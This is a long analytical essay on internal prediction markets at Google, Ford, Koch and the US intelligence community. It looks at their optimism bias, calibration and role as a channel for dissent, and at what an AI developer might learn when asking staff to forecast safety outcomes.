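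None of the comparisons at these four companies involved a deadline, and few involved an outcome that the traders could do much to change. Employees can influence sales, but a Ford engineer has almost no control over how many trucks dealers sell next week, and nobody at Koch could control the unemployment rate. A wrong forecast of either reflects little on the trader's own competence. Google did have markets on project deadlines, and their prices clearly overstated the chance of finishing on time.

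The published results may also make company markets as a group look better than they are, because companies decide whether to share their data with researchers, and one whose market had failed would have less reason to do so. Some of the researchers also had ties to the companies. Chen worked at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, Cowgill had been a Google employee who helped to create its market, and Zitzewitz had worked at both Google and Ford. Their papers still report unfavourable results in detail, including those from the Ford features market.

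An AI developer could reasonably expect results like those in Ford's sales market when its staff forecast weekly counts of service outages or user reports of harmful answers, for example. Predicting whether a new model will pass an outside safety test is closer to the question about car features, since staff would be predicting how outsiders will judge something that they or their colleagues built. If staff gave one safeguard a 70% chance of passing and another 30%, the developer might trust the order more than either number, and take the 30% as a serious warning.

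## Optimism in Google's internal markets

Unlike the records of Hewlett-Packard, Intel, Ford and Koch, Google's include a large set of bets by employees on their own company's deadlines. Google's first internal market, Prophit, opened in April 2005. Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed the trading up to September 2007, by which time 1,465 employees had made 70,706 trades in 270 markets. The figures below come from the 2013 draft of their study and from an earlier paper on the same data, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008).

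The organisers opened about 25 to 30 markets each quarter, all designed to resolve by the end of it. The markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals. About 15% of them were about whether a project would finish on time, such as whether Gmail would have a chat feature by the end of the quarter. Another 20% forecast demand for Google's products, 10% forecast quality ratings and 19% concerned outside events, such as whether Apple would launch a computer with an Intel chip. A third were for fun, including one on the reviews of a Star Wars film. Trading in the fun markets rose and fell with trading in the serious ones, so the fun markets may have kept people interested.

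Everyone started the quarter with the same amount of play money, called Goobles, and each winning contract paid one Gooble. At the end of the quarter, traders exchanged their Goobles for tickets in the $10,000 prize raffle. Google showed the prices on the home page of its internal website.

The traders were unrepresentative of the staff. Fewer than a quarter of the 6,425 employees with accounts ever made a trade. Those who did were more likely than their colleagues to write software and to work at headquarters, and four times as likely to be on the company's poker mailing list. One of them wrote a trading robot that took part in about half of all trades. Many of its trades exploited moments when the prices of all the outcomes in a market added up to more than one Gooble. These trades kept the prices consistent with one another but gave no indication of whether "on time" was overpriced relative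 to "late".

Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Its chief economist, Hal Varian, explained in an interview quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that anyone who saw the prices in such a market might become an insider under securities law. The data therefore cannot show whether staff were too hopeful about the company's finances.

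### Prices against product managers' estimates

For questions about quantities, the organisers asked the relevant product manager to divide the possible results into ranges that seemed equally likely. Managers often looked up past figures or made statistical forecasts to set these ranges. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the ranges with first-day prices in 52 markets about demand, as they did at Koch.

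The market's mean squared error was 27% lower than the manager's, so its typical miss was about 15% smaller. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance (p = 0.00004). Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the combination of the two forecasts that best predicted the results gave the manager's forecast a negative weight, so Google, unlike Ford, had little to gain from combining them.

The traders had the same advantage as at Koch, since they saw the ranges before they bet. A more serious limitation is that all 52 markets were about demand. Google had no such estimates for deadlines, where its market was most biased. The data cannot show whether its prices were better or worse than what managers privately expected about their own projects.

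### How to detect optimism in prices

The organisers first checked the market's calibration, according to Cowgill's announcement, quoted in the Institute for the Future's blog post *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well*. A market can pass this test and still be far too optimistic, because overpriced "on time" contracts and underpriced "late" contracts offset each other when pooled. In Google's two-outcome markets, Cowgill and colleagues found that contracts on the better outcome for the company traded at 46 cents on average and paid 20, while contracts on the worse outcome traded at 56 and paid 79. Pooled, the contracts traded at 51 and paid 49, which looks almost perfect.

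Cowgill and Zitzewitz therefore ran a regression that separates good outcomes from bad. They scored each outcome from +1, the best for Google, to −1, the worst, with the others spaced evenly between. They could do this for 157 of the 270 markets, leaving out the fun ones and those where it was unclear what Google should hope for. Then they fitted this equation to 37,910 trades:

payoff − price = constant + a × (price − 1/N) + c × score

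The left side is the profit or loss on a contract held until the result is known. If prices were unbiased, nothing traders knew at the time could predict it, and every term on the right would be zero. The constant measures any general tendency to overpay. N is the number of outcomes, so the second term shows whether traders overpaid for outcomes they thought had a probability above 1/N. The last term measures optimism. If c is negative, contracts on good outcomes paid less than others at the same price.

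The estimate of c was −0.103, so the best outcome for Google was overpriced by about 10 percentage points and the worst was underpriced by about 10. The estimate of a was −0.226, so traders also overpriced favourites, whether or not the favourite was good news for Google.

### Deadlines, demand and outside news

Topics differ widely around the 10-point average. In the table, a positive number means that traders overpriced the best outcome, and the last column gives the 95% interval calculated from the standard error.

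| Topic | Markets | Overpricing of the best outcome | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics with a good and a bad outcome | 157 | 10 points | 2 to 18 |
| Projects finishing on time | 38 | 24 points | 11 to 37 |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points | −8 to 25 |
| Demand for products | 51 | 4 points | −5 to 13 |
| Outside news | 42 | −11 points | −21 to −1 |

Traders were much too optimistic about deadlines and, if anything, slightly too pessimistic about outside events. This is consistent with the difference between Ford's two markets and with Koch's good results on economic statistics. Google's staff overestimated how reliably they and their colleagues would finish what they had planned, but they had no general tendency to expect good news.

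The evidence that staff were realistic about quality is weaker than it looks. Neither demand nor quality had a statistically significant bias, but the interval for quality, unlike the one for demand, includes a bias as large as 24 points. The 2008 paper also grouped the markets differently, with schedules and quality ratings in one category and company news, such as the opening of an office in Russia, in another. Those two categories together have exactly as many trades as the later draft's deadline and quality categories, so the 60 markets are probably the same. In the 2008 paper, traders overpriced good outcomes by 21 points in the schedule and quality markets and by 18 points in the company news markets, and both results were significant. It is therefore safer to say that staff were too optimistic about things under their own control than to say that they were optimistic about deadlines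 and realistic about quality.

Traders in demand markets instead underestimated how far results would land from the middle, in either direction. Most markets on quantities offered five ranges, and in five-outcome markets the middle range traded at 30 cents but paid only 18 on average. The best range for Google traded at 24 cents and paid 27, so there was no sign of optimism.

### An "on time" contract at 60 cents

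Suppose a contract on a project finishing on time trades at 60 cents. For deadline markets, the estimated constant is −0.008, a is −0.247 and c is −0.239. With two outcomes, 1/N is 0.50, so the expected profit is

−0.008 − 0.247 × (0.60 − 0.50) − 0.239 = −0.272

A trader who paid 60 cents could expect to get back about 33 cents, so a manager who read the price as a 60% chance would be almost twice as confident as the record justified.

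This figure is uncertain because the bias of 24 points has a standard error of nearly 7, which alone puts the success rate anywhere from about 20% to 46%. Throughout that range the project is more likely to be late than on time, but a manager might respond quite differently to a 20% chance than to a 46% chance. The standard errors allow for errors shared by trades in the same market or month. Even so, 38 markets over ten quarters is a small sample, and a few delays with a common cause could have affected many of them.

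The estimated bias also depends on how trades are weighted. The regression counts every trade equally, regardless of size. When the 2008 paper weighted trades by the number of contracts instead, the bias across all topics fell from about 10 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. Large trades evidently took place at more accurate prices, or in markets with less bias.

Google advised setting goals that teams would meet about 65% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how much the market prices corrected official optimism. If 65% is treated as the official forecast, the average price of 46% for good outcomes in two-outcome markets was 19 points lower, and the average payoff of 20% was another 26 points below that. On these figures, the market removed less than half of the official forecast's excess optimism, and traders shared the rest. The comparison is loose because some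 of these markets were not about company goals and the averages give most weight to the markets with the most trading. But it still shows that traders doubted the goals and were much too hopeful about them.

### Who bought the good outcomes

Google's records include employees' projects, offices and starting dates, and an internal survey asked employees to name their friends at work. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could therefore compare the two people in a trade.

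People working on the project in question and their friends made about 10% of trades. Both groups tended to take the optimistic side. The tendency was statistically significant for friends. The estimate for project members was almost as large but less precise, and could be due to chance. Their trades were not reliably profitable or unprofitable.

Newly hired employees were more optimistic as well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that someone hired two years later than a colleague leaned towards good outcomes about as strongly as a friend of the project team did. Most recruits at the time came straight from university and may not have known that Google's deadlines were goals rather than forecasts. Their optimism was in fact strongest on deadlines and demand.

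Traders with high past returns bet heavily against good outcomes and continued to earn more than others. Traders who had made many trades were more likely to sell and to bet against overpriced favourites, but they showed no clear tendency to bet against good outcomes. Software engineers showed no clear tendency to do so either, and they earned higher returns than other staff mainly by correcting other pricing errors. Employees at headquarters did lean against good outcomes, though the estimate is only marginally statistically significant. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe these groups as a counterweight to the project teams because they knew enough to judge a project but had less reason to hope it would succeed. That is plausible, though the evidence that they corrected optimism in particular is strongest for traders with high past returns.

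### Yesterday's share price and the next desk

The bias also moved with Google's share price. After the shares rose 2% in a day, a fairly ordinary movement at the time, traders priced good outcomes 3 to 4 points higher than usual. The effect was gone a day later.

If the shares had risen because of real news about Google's prospects, the contracts should have stayed higher. The same is true if employees had been responding to a lasting increase in their wealth. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that the whole company's mood had changed for a day. The pattern held for deadline markets on their own, where it is hardest to see how one day's share price could make a program more likely to be finished on time. The pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the 2008 paper weighted trades by size.

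That paper was mainly about how opinions spread inside the company. Cowgill and colleagues had the exact position of each desk in four of Google's American offices. For each trade, they checked which contracts people near the buyer and the seller already held. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, an employee was 12% to 20% more likely to be on the same side. The effect weakened with distance, and Zitzewitz told The Dartmouth (2008), a student newspaper, that only 100 feet away was "like a different city." Employees on different floors of a building bet no more alike than employees in different cities.

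Google moved its American staff to new desks about every 90 days. Their bets resembled those of colleagues they had sat near three months earlier, but hardly resembled those of colleagues they would sit near three months later. Sitting close together therefore seems to have caused the similarity, rather than like-minded people choosing to sit together. Professional contacts also bet alike, but friends who did not share an office or a line of work did not.

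The 1,465 traders therefore did not supply 1,465 independent opinions. The result does not show that their shared opinions were wrong, since neighbours can pass on facts as easily as optimism. It also provides little evidence about company-wide optimism, the correlated error that matters most for a company's forecasts. Optimistic employees on one floor can offset pessimistic ones on another, but optimism that everyone shares raises the price itself, so a method that compares each buyer with the seller cannot detect it.

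### Strategic or sincere

Employees had a motive to inflate prices, because a high price for "on time" made their team look good on the internal home page, where the whole company could see it. The bias was largest on questions where employees' own performance was at stake. Cowgill and Zitzewitz accept this as a sign of strategic optimism.

According to Search Engine Journal, Google let employees take part anonymously so that they had no reason to lie or flatter, although it published the names of the most successful traders. Anonymity removes the reason to flatter the boss, but it would not have stopped project members who wanted a high price from raising it, because they gain just as much if nobody knows who raised it.

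Most of the evidence still suggests that the optimism was sincere. New employees were among the most optimistic, including about other people's projects, and few of them could have gained much by misleading management. A strategic trader also has no obvious reason to trade more optimistically the day after Google's share price rises. The bias later shrank even though the incentive to look good remained.

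None of these points is decisive. The share price explains day-to-day swings of 3 or 4 points, but not the average bias of 10 points or the 24-point bias on deadlines. Strategic optimism could also have faded, if people who tried to manipulate prices gave up once other traders learned to bet against them. Friends of the team may have wanted to help it, or may have believed what its members told them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think that strategy, overconfidence, mood and inexperience all played a part, but they cannot tell from their data how much each contributed.

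Project teams and their friends made only a tenth of the trades. Even if they bet strategically, the other traders must have failed to correct the price, which stayed 24 points too high on average. Most of those other traders had no project to protect, so a good part of the bias probably came from what they believed.

### Whether the bias faded

Cowgill and Zitzewitz report in the published version of their study that the inefficiencies "generally become smaller over time". In the draft, they fitted a straight line to the optimism bias over the two and a half years. The line starts with good outcomes overpriced by about 21 points and ends with them underpriced by about 8 points.

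Estimates for each year in the 2008 paper suggest a less steady decline:

| Period | Overpricing of the best outcome | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2005 | 21 points | 8 to 34 |
| 2006 | 3 points | −5 to 10 |
| January to September 2007 | 9 points | −4 to 22 |

Most of the improvement came after the first three quarters. There was less trading by 2007, and the estimate for that year is consistent with either no bias or as much as in 2005. These figures cover all topics together, and neither paper reports whether the largest bias, on deadlines, faded at the same rate.

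It is also uncertain whether the traders changed. Google may have had bad luck with its projects in 2005, which would have made reasonable forecasts look too optimistic in hindsight. Cowgill and colleagues doubt this because Google's share price rose fastest that year, when the apparent bias was greatest. However, a company's share price can rise sharply while its software projects run late.

The bias seemed to grow as trading in a market continued. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found almost no optimism in a contract's first five trades. Good outcomes were overpriced by about 6 points from the 11th trade to the 25th, 13 points from the 51st to the 100th and 16 points from the 101st to the 200th. This is worrying because more trading is supposed to improve prices. The pattern resembles Seybert and Bloomfield's experiment, in which traders mistook each other's hopeful bets for information.

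Another possible explanation is that the contracts with hundreds of trades came from a different mix of markets. Deadline markets had about 305 trades each, usually divided between two contracts, or roughly 150 per contract. Demand markets had about 243, usually divided among five, or roughly 50 per contract. Trades after the hundredth would therefore come mostly from deadline markets, which had the largest bias. Only 46 of the 157 markets had a contract that reached its 101st trade.

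The timing of trades within the quarter supports this explanation. In the 2008 paper's breakdown of trades by month instead of by number, good outcomes were overpriced by 12 points in the first month of a quarter, 11 in the second and 7 in the third. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but they give no sign that optimism built up as a deadline approached. They also mean that prices were most misleading early in the quarter, when a manager had the most time to act on them.

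Learning and selection could both have reduced the bias over the years. Traders saw their bets settled every quarter, and the experienced ones made fewer mistakes of some kinds. Only 36% of those who traded in one quarter traded again in the next, and people who had made money were somewhat more likely to return. This selection could have made the remaining traders more accurate even if no individual learned anything, and the rest of the staff could have stayed as optimistic as before.

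### Google's second market

Prophit ran its last markets in 2011. Dan Schwarz, then an engineer at Google, opened a successor called Gleangen in April 2020, shortly after the company sent its staff home because of Covid-19. Early questions were about when offices would reopen and when vaccines would arrive, and later ones covered the company's main products and its work on language models. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that by the end of 2022, about ten times as many employees had placed bets on Gleangen as on Prophit, and more than 1,000 traded each month.

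In a footnote to the same article, Schwarz writes that he replicated two of Prophit's findings with Gleangen: traders overestimated how often good things would happen to Google, and people who sat close together bet alike. He gives no figures, so a reader can't tell how large the effects were, which topics they covered or whether they faded. The second finding is a little puzzling because almost nobody was at a desk in the office when the market began, though many employees returned during the period he describes. Schwarz had built the market and had access to its records, so his report is worth taking seriously, but nobody outside Google can check it.

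The published material on Gleangen doesn't answer the question either. In *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, Schwarz and Taylor (2021) describe more than 175,000 predictions by over 10,000 employees and judge the market "fairly accurate". Their chart compares the market's probabilities with results for its first 200 yes-or-no questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the chart's lack of labels makes it unclear whether the forecasts were overconfident or underconfident. Even with labels, the chart would not separate good outcomes for Google from bad ones, so it could hide a bias like Prophit's.

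A larger set of Gleangen's forecasts became public when *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) compared employees' predictions with those of a language model. Five of Gleangen's nine question categories were about Google itself. Pratt and colleagues removed those five because a model trained on public text would have been at an unfair disadvantage. The remaining 692 questions are about Covid-19, finance, the technology industry and miscellaneous events. They resemble Prophit's markets on outside news, where there was no optimism.

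If Schwarz's replication is right, Google as a company had not learned what Prophit's traders had about how often its plans succeed. Most of the people who lost Goobles on late projects in 2005 were not in the market 15 years later, and a much larger workforce had to learn the same thing for itself.

### What the traders of 2005 had

Prophit's traders had an unusually good chance to discover this because they could bet on a couple of dozen or more new questions every quarter and knew all the results within three months. By the end of 2005, Google had settled markets on three successive rounds of company goals. Schwarz and Taylor likewise advise companies to ask first about the next quarter rather than the next year.

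Google also had thousands of employees who understood software projects and could find out how they were going. The company was open with staff about its goals, so an engineer with no connection to Gmail could judge whether the team would meet its deadline and bet that it wouldn't. About 90% of trades came from people who neither worked on the project in question nor had friends who did. A company that restricts a market on a confidential project to the people working on it excludes those traders and keeps the people with the most reason to hope the project succeeds.

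## The US intelligence community's prediction market and dissent from official assessments

Intelligence agencies cannot be as open with their staff as Google was, which makes them more like an AI developer with an unreleased model. Much of what their analysts know is secret, so outsiders cannot check it. Analysts from several agencies agree on important assessments before policymakers see them, and anyone who disputes the result may be contradicting the managers who decide on promotions. Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015) quotes a source who says that neither government organisations nor companies welcome bad news.

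However, analysts mostly predict what foreign governments and armed groups will do, whereas an AI developer's staff would often predict how well their own work will turn out. An analyst may want the official view to be right because colleagues wrote it, but usually has no other stake in whether a coup happens. An intelligence market is therefore a better test of whether staff will contradict an official view than of whether they share its optimism.

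### How agencies record disagreement

The US intelligence community already has formal ways to record dissent. In a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment, an agency that disagrees can explain why in a footnote or a separate note. The State Department's intelligence bureau did this in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, disputing the majority view of the country's nuclear weapons programme. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) quotes an expert who credits the National Intelligence Council, which produces these estimates, with making dissent a regular part of its work.

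Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for written analysis, also requires analysts to consider alternatives to their own conclusions (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

Footnotes and alternative analyses give reasons, which a market price does not. But a footnote usually gives the view of a whole agency, so an analyst who doubts the majority view cannot use one to dissent if their own agency agrees with it. A market could give that analyst another way to register doubt.

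The official vocabulary makes such doubts hard to see. Since 2015 the directive has defined "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. If a report calls a coup likely and a prediction market puts its probability at 57%, the two agree by the official definition, but a policymaker who took "likely" to mean 80% would see a gap of 23 points. When Ciocca and colleagues asked experts what probability they would assign to "moderately likely", most answers ranged from 50% to 75%.

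### From a cancelled public market to a classified one

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a public prediction market on world events, the Policy Analysis Market. According to the Los Angeles Times (2012), it would have let anyone with a credit card bet on foreign assassinations, coups and terrorist attacks. Members of Congress feared that terrorists could profit from attacks they had planned, and forced DARPA to abandon the project before the market opened. As a result, there were no prices to compare with official assessments, and DARPA has not revived the project.

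The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on a classified network. The office responsible for analytic standards under the Director of National Intelligence launched it with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for the agencies. Government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could join voluntarily, and they traded with points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

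Samotin and colleagues cite an estimate of 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, an average of about 44 each. Only several hundred took part regularly, so a small share probably made most of the forecasts.

Neither Samotin and colleagues nor the main study of the market's accuracy reports whether traders could see each other's names. Administrators of a classified network can usually trace what its users do, so a cautious analyst would not have counted on full anonymity. The market's record therefore cannot show how much anonymity encourages people to disagree with an official view.

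The administrators posted the questions, and traders chose which ones to bet on. The administrators decided the outcomes using reports from the BBC, Reuters or The Economist, or at least two other independent reports. In difficult cases they could consult outside experts or cancel the question. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees suggested letting analysts write some of the questions, and another wanted the National Security Council's priorities to guide the choice of questions. Both suggestions imply that the questions did not always match what analysts and policymakers wanted to know.

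The market closed because no agency wanted to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for it temporarily, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that operating a finished system was not part of their research mission. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

### Turning written reports into probabilities

The market's numerical forecasts were hard to compare with the verbal judgments in official assessments. In a 2018 study funded by IARPA, Stastny and Lehner attempted the comparison by turning passages from 41 reports into questions for the market. The reports dated from October 2012 to May 2014, and each gave the joint judgment of leading analysts from several agencies.

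The real questions are secret, so Stastny and Lehner illustrate the method with an invented one. It is based on a report that Country X faces a greater risk of violence because one group may confront another group's militia. The question is whether the groups will clash before 1 January 2014, counting only a conflict that kills at least 100 of their members within a week, including at least 10 on each side. The organisation that produced a report could edit the question before it went to the market. The final set had 99 questions, 71 with precise wording and 28 that kept the vaguer language of the reports.

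Five experienced analysts then read the reports, though nobody read all of them. For each question, a reader first gave their own probability. After reading the whole report, they gave the probability they thought it implied, then adjusted that figure for events since the report came out. Finally, they gave their own probability again.

Stastny and Lehner compared the probability that readers inferred from each report with the market price on the day the readers answered. When a report had more than one reader, Stastny and Lehner averaged the inferred probabilities and also averaged the prices from the days those readers answered. Most questions had two or three readers, and 16 had only one.

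The market's prices missed the outcomes by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for the reports, a difference that would almost never arise by chance (p < 0.0001). The market was closer on 69 of the 99 questions.

These averages can mislead because the measure rewards extreme forecasts. About 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who answered 0% to every question would have missed by only 18 points on average and beaten both the reports and the market. Stastny and Lehner got much the same result with the Brier score, so the market's advantage over the reports does not depend on this quirk.

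Newer information does not seem to explain why the traders did better, although the questions went to the market between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. If it did, the market's advantage should have grown with the delay. Instead, the advantage was 17 points on questions posted within 35 days and only about 2 points on those posted after more than 50. When readers allowed for recent events, the reports' average error fell only from 42 points to 39.

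### An error that traders and reports shared

The market was more accurate than the reports, but both greatly overestimated how often the events would happen. The table groups the 99 questions by the probability they received. The numbers of events that happened were calculated from Stastny and Lehner's percentages.

| Forecast probability | Reports: questions | Of which happened | Market: questions | Of which happened |
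|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 4 | 33 | 1 |
| 20–40% | 29 | 1 | 35 | 4 |
| 40–60% | 22 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 60–80% | 24 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| 80–100% | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The reports gave the events an average probability of about 43%, using the middle of each range, and the market gave them about 35%. Only 18% of the events happened, so the reports were about 25 points too high and the market about 17. As with deadlines at Google, the crowd was more accurate than the official figure but had most of the same bias.

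The bias was not necessarily optimism, because many of the events may have been unwelcome. Stastny and Lehner also drew the questions from passages about things that might happen, and people asked about a specific clash may find it easier to imagine than another quiet year. The researchers could not explain the poor calibration, though they suggested that the questions were unusually hard. A reader who treated the market's price as a reliable correction would still have expected about twice as many events as occurred.

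Staff could make the same error when forecasting AI accidents. If they give possible failures an average chance of 35% and only 18% happen, their forecasts are too pessimistic, even if their company's official view is too hopeful.

### Mandel's objection

In a 2019 commentary, Mandel argued that the study could not show that the market was more accurate than the reports. The readers had given their own forecasts just before estimating the probabilities the reports implied, and he doubted that they could ignore the first number when choosing the second. The two numbers had a correlation of 0.52 across 258 pairs. The reports also looked more accurate when the readers were better forecasters, and with only five readers, the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who had read them.

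Mandel also found that readers' own forecasts were more accurate than the probabilities they inferred from the reports. Their own first forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the inferred probabilities, which is about the score for answering 50% to every question. He thought the reports looked less accurate than they were because it was hard to extract a precise number from a long report.

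If so, the market's advantage may have had little to do with pooling information. Each reader worked alone, but their first forecasts were not significantly less accurate than the market's on the Brier score. After reading the reports, they did slightly better than the market. The market's lead was clearer on average error, with its prices missing by 30 points and the readers' first forecasts by 37.

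Even a real gap would have several possible causes. Traders could choose questions they felt able to answer, update their forecasts when they liked and learn from their results. Analysts who write reports usually work on topics their managers assign, follow a policymaker's timetable and are accountable for what they write. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, so readers would not have to guess what anyone meant.

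Lehner and Stastny (2019) defended their study in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, pointing out that two forecasts of the same events will tend to agree even if neither influences the other. Someone who predicts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather website's predictions will get two similar lists, because both have higher temperatures in summer.

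To separate this effect from bias, Lehner and Stastny compared the probabilities one reader inferred from the reports with another reader's personal forecasts. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when the same reader supplied both. They estimate that readers' own opinions explain about 12% of the variation in what they thought the reports implied. This estimate is very rough because it rests on five people, and in 5 of the 16 comparisons the correlation was higher between different readers than for a single reader.

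They also argue that there is no "true" probability behind a phrase such as "fair chance", so it makes sense to judge a report by what its readers understand. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what policymakers learn. But on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the probabilities readers inferred differed by at least 50 percentage points. Part of the market's advantage may therefore have come from using numbers, which the agencies could have done without a market by asking analysts to state probabilities in their reports. Lehner and Stastny say analysts avoid this because readers tend to mistake such numbers for the results of a statistical analysis.

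The reply answers Mandel's point about the correlation fairly well, but does not address his finding that individual readers forecast about as well as the market on the Brier score. The study is good evidence that the market gave policymakers more accurate information than reading the reports would have, but much weaker evidence that traders knew more than the people who wrote the reports. An AI developer comparing staff forecasts with its official view could avoid this dispute by having managers write down a probability before the poll opens.

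Access to secrets may also have helped the traders less than expected. From 2010 to 2015, IARPA ran a forecasting tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which research teams combined predictions from members of the public. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the classified market by 25% to 30%, according to Ciocca and colleagues. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such studies, attributes part of this gap to the team's better method of combining forecasts. When the public forecasters also used a market, they did about as well as the intelligence analysts. The result applies to geopolitical questions, which newspapers cover extensively. Outsiders would have less information about an unpublished safety test.

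### Why analysts and managers made little use of it

One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence assessments ever cited the market. To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals in 2021 and 2022. They sorted the answers into five explanations, and one person could give several.

| Explanation | Interviewees who gave it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, or no office was responsible for them | 60% |
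| Decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The system was hard to use | 8% |
| People did not trust a method they could not follow | 8% |

The percentages are only a rough guide, because they come mainly from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, not why this market had failed. Samotin and colleagues also found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so people who had never heard of the market, or thought it a waste of time, are probably under-represented. One analyst who had ignored the market said he had assumed its users were bored people without "an actual job".

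Some of the explanations concern threats to people's standing. One interviewee called the method disruptive because a market gives an analyst's view the same weight whatever their rank. Another thought that middle managers would fear a permanent record of their mistakes. A clear number and a score make a forecast useful as a check on official opinion, but they could also embarrass the people who would have to adopt the method.

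Other interviewees did not find the numbers useful. One argued that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Another said that policymakers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. They could ask a report's author about the evidence, but could hardly question several hundred traders.

Many interviewees thought that analysts would have had a reason to cite the forecasts if a senior official had asked to see them. About 60% supported a formal rule requiring reports to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. One supporter said the rule would stop managers from selecting only convenient evidence as a report moved up the hierarchy. An opponent expected analysts to treat it as a formality.

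The findings of Samotin and colleagues and of Ciocca and colleagues are not independent. Both teams included Horowitz and reported 25 interviews, and their papers contain a nearly identical quotation, so they probably drew on the same interviews. Ciocca and colleagues also wrote as supporters of a new forecasting system.

### Cosmic Bazaar and the American successor

Britain chose a forecasting poll, Cosmic Bazaar, instead of a market. A press article reposted in a forum thread, *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, says the American tournament inspired the system. One of its purposes is to find people with consistently good records who could help answer difficult questions in a crisis. The article quotes a description of the top 20 or so as "incredibly accurate". But some of the leaders in any large contest owe their position partly to luck, so their results on later questions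 are a better test of their skill.

Ciocca and colleagues cited Cosmic Bazaar in 2022 as a success that the United States could learn from. There is little public evidence about how the platform was performing in 2025 and 2026, or whether its forecasts had changed any official assessment. It also emphasizes finding good forecasters, which is a different aim from providing a channel for dissent. If the government mainly consults the top-ranked forecasters, it may overlook a specialist who knows one subject well but forecasts rarely.

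The National Intelligence Council announced in 2021 that it would try crowd forecasting again, with a system called INFER. While it was still under development, Ciocca and colleagues published recommendations favouring a poll over a market, with both classified and unclassified versions and possible access for allied countries. One expert they interviewed wanted both versions because specialists would dominate the classified one and, in the expert's view, are the least likely to foresee a sudden change. The expert also recalled "a fair amount of gaming" on the earlier classified system, which may mean that some traders pursued points instead of accuracy.

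### Dissent or a better average

A price can differ from the official view and still hide the strongest disagreement. Suppose a report puts the chance of a coup at 70%, and 400 analysts trade on the question. Three hundred have read the material behind the report and believe the chance is 75%. The other hundred have seen a new source and believe it is 15%. If the price roughly matches the average belief, as it did in the experiments in Milan, it will be about 60%. A policymaker would see mild doubt about the report. A footnote could have said that everyone who had seen the new source disagreed with the report.

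There appears to be no public record of officials changing an assessment because the market contradicted it, and Samotin and colleagues do not describe such a case. The market and the official reports often gave quite different probabilities, but Stastny and Lehner could publish only averages and an invented example. One interviewee argued that a few stories of forecasts influencing senior officials would do more to win over analysts than any careful study of accuracy. Supporters had an obvious reason to tell such stories if they had them, though secrecy may have prevented it.

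The most specific sign of dissent in the study comes from the readers, not the traders. In 37 instances, a reader moved their own forecast away from what they thought the report implied, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. One reader began at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and dropped to 25%. The reports contained evidence that led some readers to reject their conclusions. These instances are a small part of the data, but they suggest that a company should let its forecasters read the full safety analysis as well as the official estimate.

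Those 37 changes of mind would have been easy to miss in a market, because other traders might have reversed a move from 60% to 25% within a day, leaving no trace in the final price. A developer could preserve more dissent by publishing the spread of answers as well as the average, where groups are large enough to protect individuals, and by asking people with unusual forecasts to explain them through an outside custodian.

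The choice of questions also limits which disagreements can appear. All the questions in Stastny and Lehner's study came from the reports, so the answers could show that an official forecast was wrong but not that analysts had overlooked a danger entirely. The organisations that produced the reports could also edit the questions. Their reviewers did not trade in the market or help to draft the questions, and their changes focused on defining vague terms. But a product team allowed to edit questions about its own safety claims could narrow them to exclude the failure that worries its colleagues.

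## How managers have responded to unwelcome forecasts

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had an internal prediction market closed or limited after it forecast trouble with a project. They do not name the companies, but say one of the projects became such a public debacle that most readers would have heard of it.

### Why managers might close a market

Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that managers, including chief executives, may prefer a less precise measure of their performance. Without a market, a board usually learns how good a project was only from its results, and a chief executive can blame poor results on bad luck.

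A chief executive who expects bad news from a staff market gains from closing it, because a project that fails after a warning is more likely to have been badly run. One who is confident in the project gains from having the market, since a failure without a warning is weaker evidence of bad management. Suppose a board thinks a project is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and that well-run projects fail 30% of the time and badly run ones 60%. If the project fails, the board should put the chance that it was badly run at 67%. Now suppose a staff market gives an early warning about 80% of badly run projects and 20% of well-run ones. The chance that the failed project was badly run is then 89% if there was a warning and 33% if there wasn't.

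Senior managers may also have known about the trouble already, in which case the market mainly spread the news to everyone else. Managers might not want that if, as some theories hold, optimistic employees work harder for less pay.

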